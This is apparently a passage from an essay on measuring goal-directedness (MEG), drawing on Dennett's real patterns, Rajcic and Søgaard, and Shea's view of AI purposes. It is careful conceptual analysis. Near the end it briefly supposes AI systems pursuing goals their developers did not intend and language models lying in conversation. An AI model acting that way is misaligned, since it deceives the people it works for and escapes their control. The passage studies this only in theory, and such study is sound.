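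An experimenter could test whether the weak mouse wants the cheese by replacing the bully with a mouse that always goes left. If the weak mouse then learns to go right every time, it scores 0.69. Fixing the opponent's policy makes the calculation manageable, but the score applies only to that opponent. Solving the whole game instead might not predict real agents well. Rajcic and Søgaard cite evidence that people don't reason about one another's reasoning beyond two or three levels.

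An observer also has to decide how many agents there are. The philosopher Christian List helped develop the idea of group agency, according to which a company or a state is best understood as a goal-directed agent. *Q&A*, an interview with List by Franklin and Rachman (2026), raises the question of whether this idea also explains systems of many AI agents.

Whether goal-directedness is in the agent or in the observer's description affects the score. Suppose two mice share whatever they find, and neither can tell which side the cheese is on. One always goes left and the other always goes right, so between them they always find it.

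- As a single agent, the pair has four possible joint moves, two of which guarantee cheese. It scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69.
- As two agents who each want the pair to eat, each scores 0.69 with the other's policy held fixed, which adds up to 1.39.
- As two agents who each want to reach the cheese themselves, both score zero.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers a similar charge about the intentional stance. He reports Richard Rorty's view that the pattern in people's beliefs and desires exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett replies that a pattern can be real even if people can find it only from a certain point of view. By his test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has found that description.

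Dennett illustrates this with pictures made of 900 black and white dots, arranged in alternating black and white bands with some random errors. A list of every dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code that describes the bands and then lists the exceptions needs about 730 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the code saves nothing, so there is no pattern.

MEG is closely related to this test because an efficient code needs −log₂ *p* bits to record an event that was forecast with probability *p*. Without the cheese hypothesis, recording 1,000 left-or-right moves takes 1,000 bits. If the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time and the reader knows where the cheese was, the hypothesis reduces this to about 722 bits. The saving is about 0.28 bits per move, which equals the mouse's MEG of 0.19 nats. By Dennett's test, a positive MEG indicates a real pattern as long as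 describing the goal takes fewer bits than it saves.

If a goal must describe behaviour in fewer bits than a full record of it, goals made up to fit the behaviour are excluded. Dennett makes a similar point about giving pictures one-letter names. A system with a name for every possible picture would need names of up to 900 bits, as many as the picture itself. A utility function that rewards exactly what the agent did is like one of these names, because it is no shorter than a record of the behaviour.

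Dennett replies to Rorty that people can bet successfully on real patterns. People have become rich by selling the elaborate patterns that astrologers find in events, but never by betting on them. By contrast, anyone who bets at even odds that the mouse will go towards the cheese will win 80% of the time, whether or not other people agree that it wants cheese.

*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, argues that the way data scientists work complicates Dennett's view that high-level models are compressed descriptions of fine-grained behaviour. For example, "It wants cheese" is not a compressed record of every twitch of the mouse's whiskers. This complication matters less for MEG, which only has to predict the moves the observer has chosen to record.

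Dennett also accepts that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. That comparison fits a rescaled utility function, which always gives the same predictions as the original. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can also differ in their predictions. Two observers, Brown and Jones, might both predict Ella's behaviour well overall but disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster. Each is sometimes right and treats their own misses as noise. There may be no deeper fact about which of them has found Ella's real desires.

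However, two forecasts that disagree can't both be the best possible. Suppose that on the evenings when they disagree, Brown gives steak an 80% chance, Jones gives it 20%, and Ella orders it half the time. Each has an average logarithmic score of −0.92, while the average of their forecasts, 50%, scores −0.69. This better forecast may not correspond to any single goal, so it may still be unclear what Ella wants even though it is clear how predictable she is.

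### Relative but not arbitrary

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to observe it. This is true of MEG, which depends on the utility function, the available actions and the environment. But MEG isn't arbitrary, because once these are specified, anyone who calculates it gets the same result. For example, a mouse that always turns left scores zero when the goal is cheese.

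They also say that if we probe for intentional behaviour, we will of course find it. This is true if the observer can choose any utility function after seeing the behaviour, but not if the observer states the goal first, as the example of the mouse that always turns left shows.

The formula doesn't determine which goals or variables to consider, but some choices predict behaviour better than others. After researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, "it moves right" still predicted the network's behaviour, but "it wants the coin" no longer did. When several descriptions predict well, the choice depends on what the observer needs. Dennett says the choice between a simple pattern with many errors and a complicated one with few depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the observer can spare.

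Rajcic and Søgaard still accept these measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to simulate many interacting agents and look for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without assigning goals first. But an agent has to persist in something, so the observer still has to decide which outcomes to track.

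### Purposes of one's own

One can accept that the pattern is real and still deny that the agent has a goal. In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows for this view by distinguishing outcome-directedness, which concerns only behaviour, from goal-directedness, which requires real internal representations. In these terms, MEG measures outcome-directedness.

Shea argues that an agent also needs ways to keep its goals from undermining one another. For example, someone at a buffet has to be fairly consistent in weighing their appetite against what their friends will think. Measures based on behaviour already include this requirement. A robot that represents both "tidy the room" and "keep the toys within reach" might put the toys away and take them out again all day, and so score low for each goal.

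Looking inside an agent may not be enough to determine its goal, since part of the goal may lie outside the agent. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, but a classifier trained to identify the task from a network's weights did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly. But networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so a goal would be hard to identify from raw weights. Testing each network on both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes experimental interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores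 information about one.

Even a goal that an agent represents may not be its own. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) argues that AI agents and living things both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that the purposes of current AI agents come from outside them. Shea thinks this remains true when an AI system starts to pursue goals that its developers didn't intend. On this account, the difference doesn't depend on being made of living matter, and future AI systems could have purposes of their own.

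Suppose a student builds a robot mouse with the same policy as a live one. Both get the same MEG, but on Shea's view the robot acts for the student's purpose and the live mouse for its own. One might object that natural selection gave the live mouse its drives, much as training gives an AI system its goals. A possible reply is that developers, unlike natural selection, have purposes to impose.

Shea thinks the distinction matters for the ethics and welfare of AI and for how society should plan for AI. The distinction matters less for predicting whether an AI system will keep pursuing a harmful outcome, since an externally imposed purpose can be just as persistent.

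### Unknown drives

Goals are also harder to attribute to language models than to animals. Smith and colleagues note that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what an animal wants in most situations. An observer who knows what an animal wants can use its actions to infer what it believes. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. Observers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit its behaviour.

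One obvious candidate for a language model's goal is to reduce the error that training penalises. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal's goal is to pass on its genes. Passing on genes may explain where an animal's drives came from, but animals don't generally think about it.

Language models that only hold conversations pose a further problem, because almost all they do is talk. The best evidence that a person is lying is often an action that contradicts their words. If a model contradicts itself in conversation, it is unclear which statement, if either, reflects its beliefs. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that write software or carry out other tasks, since those models have more opportunities to act against what they say.
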